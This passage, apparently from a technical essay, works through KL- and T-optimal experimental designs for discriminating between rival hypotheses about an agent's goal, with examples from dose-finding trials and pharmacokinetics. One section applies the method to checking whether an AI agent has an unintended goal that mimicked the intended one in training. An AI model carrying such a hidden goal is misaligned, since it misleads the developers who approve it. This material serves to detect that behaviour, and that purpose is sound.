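T-optimality with indicator coding would split the runs equally between A and C. That design reaches 99.8% of the maximum KL score, so the choice of criterion hardly matters here. All the probabilities are far enough from 0 and 1 for squared errors to work well.

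### Why half the runs go to a test on which the goals agree

The design puts half of the budget on test A because β is free, even though both goals favor action 1 there and Goal 2 can fit the result perfectly. The table below shows how far each version of Goal 2 is from Goal 1 in each test.

| Goal 2's β | Divergence in A | Divergence in B | Divergence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
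| 0.354 | 0.2085 | 0.009 | 0.2085 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.512 | 1.007 |

If all the runs are in C, someone who favors Goal 2 can argue that the agent has Goal 2 but acts too erratically for its preference to show. Runs in A test that explanation, because an agent that acts entirely at random takes action 1 half the time there, whereas an agent with Goal 1 takes it 88% of the time. Under Goal 2, a higher β would account for the 88%, but it would also imply a clear preference for action 2 in C. The runs in A therefore measure how consistently the agent acts, which makes it possible to tell from C which goal it is acting on.

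B can't replace A. Under Goal 2, the choice matters most in B, so a β of only 0.5 is enough to produce the 73% that Goal 1 predicts there. A β that small only slightly worsens the fit in C. For A, Goal 2 needs a β of 2, which fits C very badly. Moving half of the runs from C to B even lowers the score from 0.111 to 0.100.

A and B can distinguish the goals without C, even though both goals prefer action 1 in each, because Goal 1 implies that the agent is more consistent in A than in B and Goal 2 implies the reverse. The best design without C puts 64% of the runs in A and scores 0.072 nats.

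All these combinations depend on β being the same in every test. If Goal 2 could have one β in A and another in C, it would fit A perfectly, and the best design would again put every run in C. The maze results of Arghal and colleagues suggest that real agents may not keep the same β across tests. An experimenter who relies on a test like A should therefore make it as similar to C as possible in everything except the values at stake.

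The score for C alone also depends on restricting β to nonnegative values. If β could be −1, an agent with Goal 2 would avoid what it wants and behave in C exactly like an agent with Goal 1, so C alone would also score zero. The 52/48 design would keep its score because its best-fitting β is positive.

### From scores to numbers of runs

The number of runs needed is the desired log-likelihood ratio divided by the score. For a likelihood ratio of 100, the target is ln 100 = 4.605, so the optimal design needs 4.605/0.2085, or about 22 runs. Using test C alone would take about 42 runs, and splitting the runs equally among the three tests would take 33.

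Suppose the agent takes action 1 in 11 of 12 runs of A and in 8 of 11 runs of C. Under Goal 1, the log-likelihood is −9.97. Under Goal 2, the agent took the preferred action 11 times in A and 3 times in C, so the best-fitting r is 14/23 and the log-likelihood is −15.39. The difference of 5.43 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 230 in favor of Goal 1.

With β held at 0.354, the log-likelihood ratio after 22 runs has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of about 2.7, so only about half of experiments this size will reach a likelihood ratio of 100. Doubling the number of runs to 44 doubles the mean but raises the standard deviation only to 3.8, so nearly nine experiments in ten should reach that ratio. An experimenter who needs a reliable answer should therefore treat 22 runs as a minimum.

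The analyst may also want to correct for having fitted β to the data. *Optimal experimental design for model selection* (López-Fidalgo and Tommasi) relates the KL-criterion to Akaike's information criterion, which subtracts one from a model's log-likelihood for each fitted parameter. In the illustration, this correction would raise the difference from 5.43 to 6.43 if β is fitted only for Goal 2. If β is also fitted for Goal 1, the two corrections cancel.

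### Actions that the rival rules out

Hypotheses that don't follow the softmax rule can give an action a probability of zero. For example, the experimenter may assume that an agent with the rival goal always takes the best action, or may estimate the rival's probabilities from 100 simulated runs in which one of the actions never occurred. If the assumed-true hypothesis gives that action a positive probability, the KL divergence is infinite. An action with zero probability under the assumed-true hypothesis adds nothing to the divergence, because the average is taken over actions that occur under that hypothesis.

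An infinite divergence makes the criterion useless for choosing a design. If the rival's probability for an action in some test is zero whatever its parameters are, every design that gives that test any share of the runs has an infinite score, even if the share amounts to less than one run. The score also doesn't show how many runs it may take to see the action and rule out the rival. Five runs give a 97% chance of seeing it if the agent takes it half the time, but a 95% chance requires about 300 runs if the agent takes it 1% of the time.

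Aletti and colleagues don't treat this case directly. When they argue that the divergence normally changes smoothly from one test to the next, they refer to models that allow the same set of responses. The experimenter can make the sets match by replacing each zero with a small probability, called a floor, and reducing the other probabilities slightly so that the total is still one.

The choice of floor can determine which test is selected. Suppose the assumed-true hypothesis gives an action a probability of 0.50 and the rival excludes it. The divergence is 1.61 nats with a floor of 0.01 and 2.76 with a floor of 0.001. Each further factor of ten adds another 1.15 nats, without limit. Suppose a second test has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 under the same two hypotheses, both well established, which give a divergence of 1.99 nats. Lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.001 then changes the preferred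 test from the second to the first, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

Very small softmax probabilities can have the same effect. If one action is worse than the other by 7 and β is 1, the agent should take it about 0.09% of the time. Few experimenters know an agent's behavior that precisely, so the probability is in effect an arbitrary floor, even though it comes from a formula.

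Simulation data can justify a floor. If an action never occurred in 100 simulated runs under the rival goal, its probability could still be as high as about 3%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With 0.03 as the floor, the first test in the example yields 1.08 nats. More simulations would support a lower floor.

The experimenter can also treat the floor as a free parameter of the rival, like β. Let ε be the probability that an agent with the rival goal takes the excluded action by mistake. With no upper limit on ε, the test alone scores zero, because ε = 0.50 fits it perfectly. As with β, a second test can help if the same ε applies there. Suppose the agent could make the same mistake in the second test, but does so only 1% of the time under the assumed-true hypothesis. With half of the runs in each test, the best-fitting ε is 0.255 and the score is 0.19 nats. This is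 far below 1.61, but it doesn't require the experimenter to invent a value for ε.

Finally, the experimenter could replace the KL divergence with a measure that stays bounded. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi suggest studying other divergences, including f-divergences, since the KL-criterion is tied to the likelihood ratio test and other tests may need other measures. The squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ_a √(p_a q_a), is an f-divergence that never exceeds 1. In the example, it is 0.23 for the first test with a floor of 0.01 and 0.27 with a floor of 0.001, compared with 0.48 for the second test, so the second test is better with either floor. However, this score is no longer the expected log-likelihood ratio per run, so it can't be converted into a number of runs in the same way. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi also list the robustness of KL-optimal designs among the open questions.

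### Four categories in a clinical trial

Fewer KL-optimal designs have been published for responses with more than two categories than for yes-or-no responses. One example comes from drug testing, where each patient has two yes-or-no outcomes, whether the drug worked and whether it was toxic, which together form four categories. The two models give the same probability for each outcome on its own at every dose and differ only in how strongly the outcomes are associated.

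A copula describes this dependence. It is a function that takes the probabilities of efficacy and toxicity and returns the probability of both. The Clayton copula produces strong dependence among low values, and the Gumbel copula produces it among high values. Each has one parameter, θ, for the strength of the dependence. Deldossi, Osmetti and Tommasi (2019), in *Optimal design to discriminate between rival copula models*, explain that the choice of copula can change the dose doctors want, the one with the highest probability of efficacy without toxicity. The paper's criterion adds a constraint that protects patients from dangerous doses.

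Tommasi gives a KL-optimal design without that constraint. She assumes the Clayton copula with θ = 2 is true and scales the dose x to run from −1 to 1. The log-odds are x − 0.5 for efficacy and x for toxicity. The first-order algorithm then puts 58% of patients at the lowest dose and 42% at the highest. Recomputing the example gives 56% and 44%, which barely changes the score. Refitting the Gumbel copula to the published design gives θ ≈ 2.17 and the following probabilities.

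| Dose | Model | Both | Efficacy only | Toxicity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Clayton | 0.153 | 0.030 | 0.116 | 0.701 |
| −1 | Gumbel | 0.123 | 0.059 | 0.146 | 0.672 |
| 1 | Clayton | 0.538 | 0.084 | 0.193 | 0.185 |
| 1 | Gumbel | 0.574 | 0.048 | 0.157 | 0.221 |

The design works for the same reason as the combination of A and C. At either dose alone, the Gumbel copula can match all four probabilities exactly, but only with θ ≈ 3.45 at the lowest dose and θ ≈ 1.57 at the highest. A single compromise value of θ makes the dependence too weak at the lowest dose and too strong at the highest.

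The result also depends on how the experimenter codes the response. If efficacy and toxicity were coded as two separate indicators, both models would predict the same means at every dose, and T-optimality would give every design a score of zero. The difference appears only with an indicator for each of the four combinations of efficacy and toxicity. An experimenter could lose evidence in the same way by separately analyzing two facts about each run of an agent, such as whether it took the coin and whether it reached the end of the level.

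The difference between the copulas is still small. The score is about 0.017 nats per patient, so the expected log likelihood ratio would reach log 100 after about 265 patients, twelve times the number of runs in the two-goal example.

Deldossi, Osmetti and Tommasi, in *An evaluation of KL-optimum designs to discriminate between rival copula models*, used simulations to test whether such a design leads to correct decisions. They used stronger dependence, with θ = 8 for Clayton and θ = 5 for Gumbel, and chose their design by a mean of its efficiencies under each copula. The design put 47% of the patients at a dose of −0.793 and 53% at −0.050. They compared it with a design that spread the patients evenly over five doses from −1 to 1. The following table shows how often a likelihood ratio procedure picked the correct copula in 5,000 simulated trials.

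| Patients | KL design, Clayton true | KL design, Gumbel true | Even spread, Clayton true | Even spread, Gumbel true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.0% | 71.9% | 60.5% | 32.6% |
| 200 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 67.5% | 43.1% |
| 500 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 92.8% | 81.1% |

With the KL design, 500 patients gave more correct decisions than 1,000 patients spread evenly. The results for 100 evenly spread patients are harder to interpret, because the share of correct decisions, averaged over the two copulas, is below the 50% expected from guessing. A poor design provides little evidence, but it shouldn't make decisions worse than guessing, so the decision procedure probably accounts for part of the gap. It compares two simulated p-values instead of choosing the copula with the higher likelihood. With 1,000 patients, both designs do much better than guessing, but the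 even spread still leads to the wrong copula in 7% to 19% of trials, compared with less than 1% for the KL design.

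## How the tests change with the hypothesis assumed true

Both criteria require the experimenter to assume one hypothesis is true before collecting any data. The experimenter fixes that hypothesis's parameters at nominal values and lets the other's be refitted. Assuming the other hypothesis instead swaps these roles, which can change the chosen tests under either criterion. It also reverses the order of the KL divergence, which matters only for KL-optimality because the squared difference used in T-optimality is the same in both directions. Even when the experimenter assumes the right hypothesis, the tests chosen under both criteria still depend on the nominal values.

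### The order of the divergence

The effect of the order is easiest to see when neither hypothesis has free parameters to refit. Suppose the agent has two actions and the hypotheses make mirror-image predictions in tests Y and Z.

| Test | P(action 1), hypothesis 1 | P(action 1), hypothesis 2 | Squared difference | Nats per run if 1 is true | Nats per run if 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.240 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
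| Z | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Squared error doesn't distinguish between the tests. Under the KL-criterion, Y is better if the experimenter assumes hypothesis 1 is true, and Z is better if they assume hypothesis 2 is. If the assumption is wrong, the chosen test has an efficiency of 0.64/1.61, or 39%, so the experimenter needs about two and a half times as many runs for the same expected evidence.

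The difference comes from action 2, which is very unlikely under one of the hypotheses in each test. If hypothesis 1 is true, the agent takes action 2 in half of the runs of Y. Under hypothesis 2, that action has a probability of only 0.01, so each occurrence multiplies the odds in favor of hypothesis 1 by 50. Each occurrence of action 1 only divides them by 1.98. In Z, the agent rarely takes action 2 if hypothesis 1 is true, so the evidence has to come from action 1, which multiplies the odds by only 1.98 each time.

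In the KL-optimal test, therefore, the hypothesis assumed true often produces an outcome that the rival nearly rules out. How much it matters which hypothesis is assumed true depends on how close the extreme probability is to 0 or 1. The following table replaces 0.99 with other values and keeps hypothesis 1 as the true one.

| Extreme probability | Nats per run in Y | Nats per run in Z | Efficiency of Z |
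|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.131 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 1.614 | 0.637 | 39% |
| 0.999 | 2.761 | 0.685 | 25% |

The score of Y grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, but the score of Z cannot exceed ln 2 (0.693 nats) because action 1 can at most double the odds.

When the hypotheses are close, it hardly matters which one is assumed true. *Robust Discrimination Designs* gives a general version of this result for two models of the same family whose means differ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. With n runs and an average divergence of D, the log-likelihood ratio is then approximately normal, with standard deviation √(2nD) and a mean of nD if one model is true and −nD if the other is. These two distributions differ only in the sign of the mean, so the same D determines both kinds of error.

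### Which error each order controls

An experimenter who must choose between the two hypotheses can make two mistakes: rejecting hypothesis 1 when it is true, or accepting it when hypothesis 2 is true. By Stein's lemma, if the experimenter keeps the probability of the first mistake below a fixed limit, the probability of the second can fall roughly like exp(−nD), where n is the number of observations and D is the average of KL(P₁, P₂) over the design.

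Abou Faycal, Fahs and Issa (2025), in *The Generalized Chernoff–Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples*, prove a version that doesn't require the observations to be identically distributed or independent, so it covers designs that mix several tests. The proof also shows why the divergence is taken in this order. Suppose the experimenter accepts hypothesis 1 whenever the log-likelihood ratio is close to nD, its mean under that hypothesis. If hypothesis 1 is true and n is large, the ratio is nearly always close to nD. Data with such a ratio are about exp(nD) times less probable under hypothesis 2, so an agent that follows hypothesis 2 produces them with probability at most about exp(−nD). No other rule can do much better, because any rule that nearly always accepts hypothesis 1 when it is true must also accept it for most of these data.

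Tests Y and Z show the effect with 20 runs. In Y, the experimenter can accept hypothesis 1 if action 2 occurs at least six times. The chance of wrongly rejecting hypothesis 1 is then 2.1%, and the chance of wrongly accepting it is about 1 in 29 million. In Z, the experimenter can accept hypothesis 1 if action 2 occurs at most once. The chance of wrongly rejecting it is similar, at 1.7%, but the chance of wrongly accepting it is about 1 in 50,000.

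The lemma describes a long-run rate, and 20 runs are too few for exp(−nD) to be accurate. For Y it would give about 10⁻¹⁴, far below 1 in 29 million. The log-likelihood ratio in Y has a mean of 32 under hypothesis 1 but a standard deviation of 10, so a rule that rarely rejects hypothesis 1 when it is true must accept it even when the evidence is much weaker than average.

Let hypothesis 1 be the goal that a developer intended and hypothesis 2 an unintended goal that produced the same behavior in training. Rejecting hypothesis 1 when it is true is a false alarm. Accepting it when hypothesis 2 is true means approving an agent with the wrong goal. If the developer can tolerate a fixed rate of false alarms and mainly wants to avoid approving the wrong agent, the relevant divergence is the one from the intended goal to the unintended one. The developer should therefore design the experiment as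 if the agent had the intended goal, even though the worry is that it doesn't, because approving an agent safely requires seeing behavior that is common under the intended goal and very rare under the other.

Suppose the developer intended the agent in the two corridors discussed at the beginning to get the coin. The corridor with the distant coin is then better for avoiding a wrong approval, because the probability of one falls at a rate of 1.007 nats per run, compared with 0.829 in the corridor with the nearby coin. If the developer instead fixes the probability of a wrong approval and wants as few false alarms as possible, the corridor with the nearby coin is better.

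This differs from the usual explanation of the KL-criterion in terms of power. In *Robust Discrimination Designs*, the rival is the default hypothesis. The experimenter limits the probability of wrongly rejecting it, and the design should maximize the probability of rejecting it when the assumed-true model is correct. When the models are close, maximizing the KL divergence achieves this, because the order of the models in the divergence doesn't matter. When they are far apart, Stein's lemma implies that the probability of failing to reject the rival falls at a rate given by the divergence in the opposite order, from the rival to the assumed-true model.

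With hypothesis 2 as the default and a 5% limit on rejecting it wrongly, 20 runs of Y have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing to reject it when hypothesis 1 is true. For Z, the chance is about 1 in 29 million. Z is therefore more powerful, although the KL-criterion with hypothesis 1 assumed true selects Y. With only three runs, Y is more powerful. In Y, the experimenter can reject hypothesis 2 as soon as action 2 occurs, which gives a power of 87.5%. In Z, even three occurrences of action 1 aren't enough to reject hypothesis 2, because they have a probability of 12.5% under it. The KL score, which is the expected log-likelihood ratio under the hypothesis assumed true, therefore doesn't always rank tests by power.

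Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2019), in *Active Hypothesis Testing*, extend Stein's lemma to several hypotheses and a choice of experiments. For each hypothesis i, they find the shares that maximize the smallest average divergence from i to any other hypothesis. This is the same calculation as the linear program for the KL-criterion with a finite list of rivals. The maximum is the fastest rate at which the probability of wrongly declaring i can fall while the experimenter keeps the chance of missing i small. The result applies when every log-likelihood ratio is bounded, which excludes rivals that give zero probability to a possible action.

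### When both errors matter equally

An experimenter who cares equally about both mistakes may simply accept the hypothesis with the higher likelihood. The error rates then depend on the Chernoff information, which for one test is

C(p,q) = max over s between 0 and 1 of −ln Σ_a p_a^s q_a^(1−s).

Swapping p and q only swaps s and 1 − s, so the Chernoff information is the same whichever hypothesis is assumed true. For two fixed hypotheses, the overall probability of error is a weighted average of the probabilities of the two mistakes, so its long-run rate of decline is set by the mistake whose probability falls more slowly. *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) identifies the Chernoff information as the fastest rate that any decision rule can achieve.

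Y and Z both have a Chernoff information of 0.273 nats, so they are equally good by this measure. In Y, this number is the divergence to either hypothesis from the behavior of an agent that takes action 2 in 14.9% of runs. Most wrong decisions happen when chance makes an agent's actions look like this one's. With 20 runs of Y, the likelihood is higher under hypothesis 1 if action 2 occurs three or more times. The probability of a wrong decision is 0.02% if hypothesis 1 is true and 0.10% if hypothesis 2 is true. In Z, these two probabilities are swapped.

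Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, prove that when an experimenter can choose among several tests to tell two hypotheses apart, the fastest long-run rate at which the larger of the two error probabilities can fall is the largest Chernoff information of any single test. Repeating that test achieves this rate. Choosing each test based on earlier results can't improve the rate for two hypotheses, but they give an example with three hypotheses where it does. The two-hypothesis result requires each hypothesis to fix the probabilities of the test results. A goal with an unknown β is a family of hypotheses, which is why repeating a single test was not optimal in the example with tests A, B and C.

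The Chernoff information is smaller than either divergence because the experimenter must always choose a hypothesis. Kartik and colleagues also let the experimenter declare the result inconclusive, but require the experimenter to declare the correct hypothesis with a probability approaching one. If the experimenter can also adapt the tests to earlier results, the probability of a wrong declaration falls in the long run at the smaller of the two KL rates. For Y and Z this rate is 1.61 nats per run, about six times the rate for a forced choice.

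### Which hypothesis can refit

In the example with tests A, B and C, Goal 1 was true with β = 1 and Goal 2 could have any nonnegative β. The optimal design put 52% of the runs in A and 48% in C. Now suppose that Goal 2 is true with β = 1 and Goal 1 can have any nonnegative β. The values are the same as before.

| Test | d under Goal 2 | P(action 1) under Goal 2 | d under Goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
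| A | 1 | 0.731 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0.269 | 1 |

The KL-optimal design now puts 52% of the runs in B, which received none before, and 48% in C. A no longer receives any. The scores below are in nats per run.

| Design | If Goal 1 is true | If Goal 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| 52% A, 48% C | 0.2085 | 0.098 |
| 52% B, 48% C | 0.098 | 0.2085 |
| All in C | 0.111 | 0.111 |

If Goal 2 is true, the old design has an efficiency of 47%. It would take about 47 runs, instead of 22, to reach an expected log-likelihood ratio of ln 100. Putting every run in C would be slightly better than pairing C with the wrong second test.

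As before, the second test must be one that the rival hypothesis can fit only with a high β, because a high β makes it fit C poorly. When Goal 1 is true, that test is A. When Goal 2 is true, it is B. The agent then takes action 1 in 88% of the runs of B, and Goal 1 needs a β of 2 to fit that, compared with only 0.5 to fit A.

The order of the two hypotheses in the KL divergence does not cause this change of tests. If β were fixed at 1 for both goals, C would have the highest score whichever goal was true, at 0.462 nats in both directions. The T-optimal design with indicator coding also changes in the same way as the KL-optimal design, from an equal split between A and C to an equal split between B and C, even though squared differences are symmetric. If the experimenter assumes the wrong goal, the T-optimal design has a T-efficiency of 51%.

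### When one hypothesis contains the other

If the rival contains the assumed-true hypothesis as a special case, refitting the rival removes the whole difference between them. For example, a quadratic can match a constant exactly if its linear and squared terms have coefficients of zero. If the experimenter assumes the constant is true, every design scores zero, so the criterion gives no basis for choosing one. The experimenter has to assume the larger model is true.

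The same thing can happen with goals. An agent that acts at random corresponds to β = 0 under any softmax goal hypothesis. If the experimenter assumes the agent is random and lets Goal 1 have any nonnegative β, the best fit is β = 0, and no test can provide growing evidence against Goal 1. The data can only show that β is small. If the experimenter instead requires β to be at least 0.5 under Goal 1, the hypotheses become distinguishable, and Test A is the best of the three tests, at 0.120 nats per run. A mixed goal with unknown weights, such as wanting both the coin and the right-hand end, likewise contains each pure goal as a special case.

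For nested models, the statistical procedure usually treats the two hypotheses differently anyway. The analyst keeps the smaller model unless the data provide enough evidence against it. Harman and Müller trace this asymmetry to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the basic result on the most powerful way to test one hypothesis against another. They argue that when neither model contains the other, the design problem is often symmetric, because the experiment is meant to find out which one is true. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" are such a pair. The experimenter can assume either one is true, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other.

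### The wrong assumption in a dosing study

Pharmacologists have simulated paracetamol overdoses to measure how much a wrong assumption worsens a design. Published reports disagreed about how the body removes the drug after an overdose. One model had linear elimination, in which the removal rate is proportional to the concentration. The other had saturable elimination, in which the rate follows a Michaelis–Menten curve and levels off at high concentrations. The pharmacologists chose parameters that made the models behave similarly at normal doses of up to 2 grams but differently after an overdose such as 30 grams.

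They then compared three designs, each combining T-optimality with a criterion for estimating parameters. The first assumed linear elimination, the second assumed saturable elimination, and the third allowed for either. For each design and each true model, they simulated 100 data sets and counted how often a likelihood ratio test identified the correct model.

| True model | Design assuming linear elimination | Design assuming saturable elimination | Design allowing for either |
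|---|---|---|---|
| Linear elimination | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| Saturable elimination | 13% | 87% | 87% |

Each of the first two designs did better when its assumption was correct. The loss from a wrong assumption was 30 percentage points in one direction and 74 in the other. With 100 data sets, each percentage has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so chance can't explain these differences. The pharmacologists had chosen the number of subjects to give power of around 60%, so that differences between designs would be visible. A much larger trial would probably have narrowed the gaps.

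The first design may have done so badly under saturable elimination because the two models are nearly nested. When the constant K in a Michaelis–Menten curve is very large, the curve is almost a straight line over the range of concentrations in the body. If the saturable model's parameters are free, it can therefore match the linear one almost perfectly, so the T-criterion is close to zero for every design and helps little in choosing between them. The designs were also used to estimate parameters, so we can't tell from the results how much of the loss came from the T-criterion alone.

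### Wrong nominal values

An experimenter who assumes the right hypothesis can still get a poor design by guessing its parameters wrongly. Designs for estimating parameters have this problem only when the model is nonlinear, but Dette and colleagues point out that T-optimal designs have it even when both models are linear in their parameters.

Comparing a straight line with a cubic shows how serious this can be. Suppose the true mean is x³ + bx² for x between −1 and 1. Adding a straight line to this mean wouldn't change the design, because the rival is a straight line and could match the addition exactly. A formula that Dette and colleagues derived in 2012 gives the T-optimal design for b between 0 and 1, which puts 1/6 of the observations at −(1 + b)/2, half at 1/2 − b/6 and 1/3 at 1. If the experimenter guesses that b = 1, the points are −1, 1/3 and 1.

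If b is really 0, this design has an efficiency of 35%, and if b is −1, 25%. If b is −1/3, its efficiency is zero. The curve x³ − x²/3 has the values −4/3, 0 and 2/3 at the three points, and the straight line x − 1/3 has the same values there, so no number of observations at these points could show that the true curve isn't a line. Observations at a fourth point could distinguish this curve from a line, but the T-optimality criterion doesn't call for one because it depends only on the guessed curve.

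In a nonlinear example from 2013, Dette and colleagues compared the Michaelis–Menten model with the EMAX model, which adds a constant to the same curve and is common in dose-response studies. They assumed that the EMAX model was true, with mean c + x/(K + x), and let x range from 1 to 2. The T-optimal design always included both ends of this range and one point between them, but the share of observations at each point could change greatly.

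| c | K | Middle point | Share at x = 1 | Share at middle point | Share at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.39 | 24.7% | 49.9% | 25.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.38 | 25.3% | 49.9% | 24.8% |
| −1/2 | 2 | 1.21 | 4.0% | 58.4% | 37.6% |
| −1/2 | 1 | 1.59 | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |

Halving K hardly changes the design when c = 1, but it raises the share at x = 1 from 4% to 62% when c = −1/2.

Dette and colleagues also calculated the loss of efficiency from guessing c = −1/4 when it is really −1, with K guessed correctly. The efficiency was above 50% for K below 2, and between 15% and 40% for K between 2 and 3 or between 5.5 and 6. For K between 3 and 5.5 it was below 15%, so an experimenter would need more than six times as many observations as with the correct guess of c.

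The reason is probably a change of sign. With c = −1/4, the guessed curve crosses zero at x = K/3, which lies between 1 and 2 when K is between 3 and 6. A Michaelis–Menten curve with a positive K can't change sign there, so the two curves are easy to tell apart. But with c = −1, the true curve is negative throughout the range, so a design based on the guess relies on a difference that doesn't exist.

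The nominal value of β matters much less in the example with tests A, B and C. Suppose Goal 1 is true and the experimenter uses the design that is optimal for β = 1, with 52% of the runs in A and 48% in C. If β is really 0.5 or 2, the design is still about 99.9% efficient, but the required number of runs changes considerably. The score is 0.065 nats per run for β = 0.5 and 0.462 for β = 2, so reaching an expected log-likelihood ratio of ln 100 takes about 71 runs for β = 0.5, 22 for β = 1 and 10 for β = 2. If the agent is more erratic than planned, with β = 0.5, then 22 runs provide on average less than a third of the evidence needed, even though they are divided almost optimally between the tests.

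## Designs that do not commit to one hypothesis

In the example with tests A, B and C, a wrong guess about β barely changed the best shares, but a wrong guess about the goal cut the design's efficiency to 47%. An experimenter can avoid guessing the goal by averaging over both possibilities, designing for the worse case, refitting both hypotheses, or using earlier results to choose later tests, though each method needs its own assumption.

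### Averaging over both hypotheses

Tommasi and López-Fidalgo (2010), in *Bayesian optimum designs for discriminating between models with any distribution*, replace the assumption that one hypothesis is true with prior probabilities, which the experimenter chooses before seeing any data. Hypothesis 1 gets a probability π and hypothesis 2 gets the rest. Each hypothesis also gets a prior distribution for its parameters. Let I₁(ξ,θ₁) be the KL-criterion when hypothesis 1 is true with parameters θ₁ and hypothesis 2 can refit, and let I₂(ξ,θ₂) be the criterion with the roles swapped. The Bayesian KL-criterion is

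I_B(ξ) = π E[I₁(ξ,θ₁)] + (1 − π) E[I₂(ξ,θ₂)],

where E is the average over the prior distribution of the parameters. Tommasi and López-Fidalgo prove that this criterion is concave, so the usual theory of optimal design still applies. Monteiro Ponce de Leon had earlier put priors on both models' parameters in a Bayesian version of T-optimality. The price is more computation, because the experimenter has to refit the rival for every parameter value in the prior.

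I_B is the expected evidence from one run before anyone knows which hypothesis is true. But when its two terms differ greatly in size, the larger one determines the design. The next table shows this for two tests and two hypotheses without free parameters. The mean efficiency gives both hypotheses equal weight.

| Test | P(action 1), hypothesis 1 | P(action 1), hypothesis 2 | Nats if 1 is true | Nats if 2 is true | Mean nats | Mean efficiency |
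|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.50 | 0.999 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 73% |
| K | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 77% |

J has the higher mean only because hypothesis 2 gives action 2 a probability of one in a thousand. To keep one such number from dominating, Tommasi divides each term by the largest value that any design can reach under the same assumption:

I_SB(ξ) = π E[I₁(ξ,θ₁)/max I₁(·,θ₁)] + (1 − π) E[I₂(ξ,θ₂)/max I₂(·,θ₂)].

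Both terms are now average efficiencies between 0 and 1, and K becomes the better test.

The division also balances the parameter values within each hypothesis. When Goal 1 is true in the A/B/C example, the best score is 0.065 nats for the erratic agent (β = 0.5) and 0.462 nats for the consistent one (β = 2). Without the division, the consistent agent would count about seven times as much, even though the erratic agent takes more runs to identify. But the standardized criterion no longer measures expected evidence, so averaging the undivided scores is better for an experimenter who wants as many nats as possible from a fixed budget.

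### Maximizing the smaller efficiency

A prior probability for a goal can be hard to defend. The experimenter can do without one by calculating a design's efficiency under each hypothesis and choosing the design whose smaller efficiency is largest. Tommasi describes a criterion of this kind for several models, each of which she compares with one larger model that contains them all. When neither of two goals contains the other, the same idea applies to the two directions of the comparison, and the criterion becomes

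min{I₁(ξ)/max I₁, I₂(ξ)/max I₂}.

A design that maximizes this minimum also maximizes some weighted average of the efficiencies, so the experimenter can search for it by varying the weights. The right weights needn't be equal. In one of Tommasi's examples, the model assumed to be true has log-odds that are quadratic in x, and the rivals are a straight line and a straight line through zero. The two efficiencies are equal, at 62.8%, when the line through zero has a weight of about 0.6.

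Equal weights do work for tests A, B and C, because swapping the two goals only swaps the roles of A and B, and of the two actions in C. The largest possible score is 0.2085 nats in both directions, so standardizing changes nothing, and the best design gives A and B the same share. Both criteria therefore give the same design, with 23.4% of the runs in A, 23.4% in B and the rest in C. The divergence, averaged over the two assumptions, is 0.155 nats in all three tests, which confirms that the design is optimal. Each pair of figures in the table gives the value if Goal 1 is true, then if Goal 2 is true. The last column gives the number of runs needed for an expected log-likelihood ratio of ln 100.

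| Design | Nats per run | Efficiency | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% A, 48% C | 0.2085, 0.098 | 100%, 47% | 22, 47 |
| 46% A, 54% C | 0.206, 0.104 | 99%, 50% | 22, 44 |
| 23% A, 23% B, 54% C | 0.155, 0.155 | 74%, 74% | 30, 30 |
| All in C | 0.111, 0.111 | 53%, 53% | 42, 42 |

The two criteria only narrowly agree here. The second design in the table never uses B, yet its average efficiency is less than a tenth of a percentage point below that of the balanced design. If the experimenter thinks Goal 1 is 51% likely instead of 50%, the Bayesian criterion selects the second design. A nearly neutral prior can therefore produce a design that almost commits to one goal.

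This happens because an average of efficiencies counts a rise from 74% to 99% as making up for a fall from 74% to 50%. The number of runs depends on one divided by the efficiency, so the fall adds more runs than the rise saves. With equal priors, the design without B needs 33 runs on average and the balanced one needs 30. Multiplying the efficiencies reduces the problem. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination* (Müller and Harman, 2018) lists a weighted product of the two T-efficiencies among the existing symmetric criteria. For KL-efficiencies with equal weights, the product is 0.55 for the balanced design and 0.49 for the one without B. Tommasi's DKL-criterion multiplies the two KL-efficiencies by measures of how precisely the design estimates each model's parameters, so it also discourages designs with too few tests to estimate those parameters.

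Protecting the worse case also has a drawback, because it gives an implausible hypothesis as much influence as a plausible one. If the experimenter also wants protection against the worst parameter values, the design may depend entirely on extreme and possibly unrealistic values. Harman and Müller object to such methods for this reason and for the amount of computation they require.

### Letting both hypotheses refit

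Harman and Müller's criterion selects a design without assuming that either model is true. Both models can be refitted, and the design should maximize d, the smallest distance between any version of one model and any version of the other. For a design with n observations, each version predicts n means, and the distance between two versions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding means.

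They justify the criterion by the probability of a correct decision. Let R be the square root of the sum of squared errors. If R is less than d/2, the data must lie closer to the true model than to any version of the other, so the likelihood ratio favors the true model. A larger d makes it more probable that R falls below d/2. The guarantee is weak, though, because R is usually about σ√n, so the condition is likely to hold only if the root-mean-square gap between the closest versions is more than about 2σ. Experiments with much smaller gaps can still lead to the right decision.

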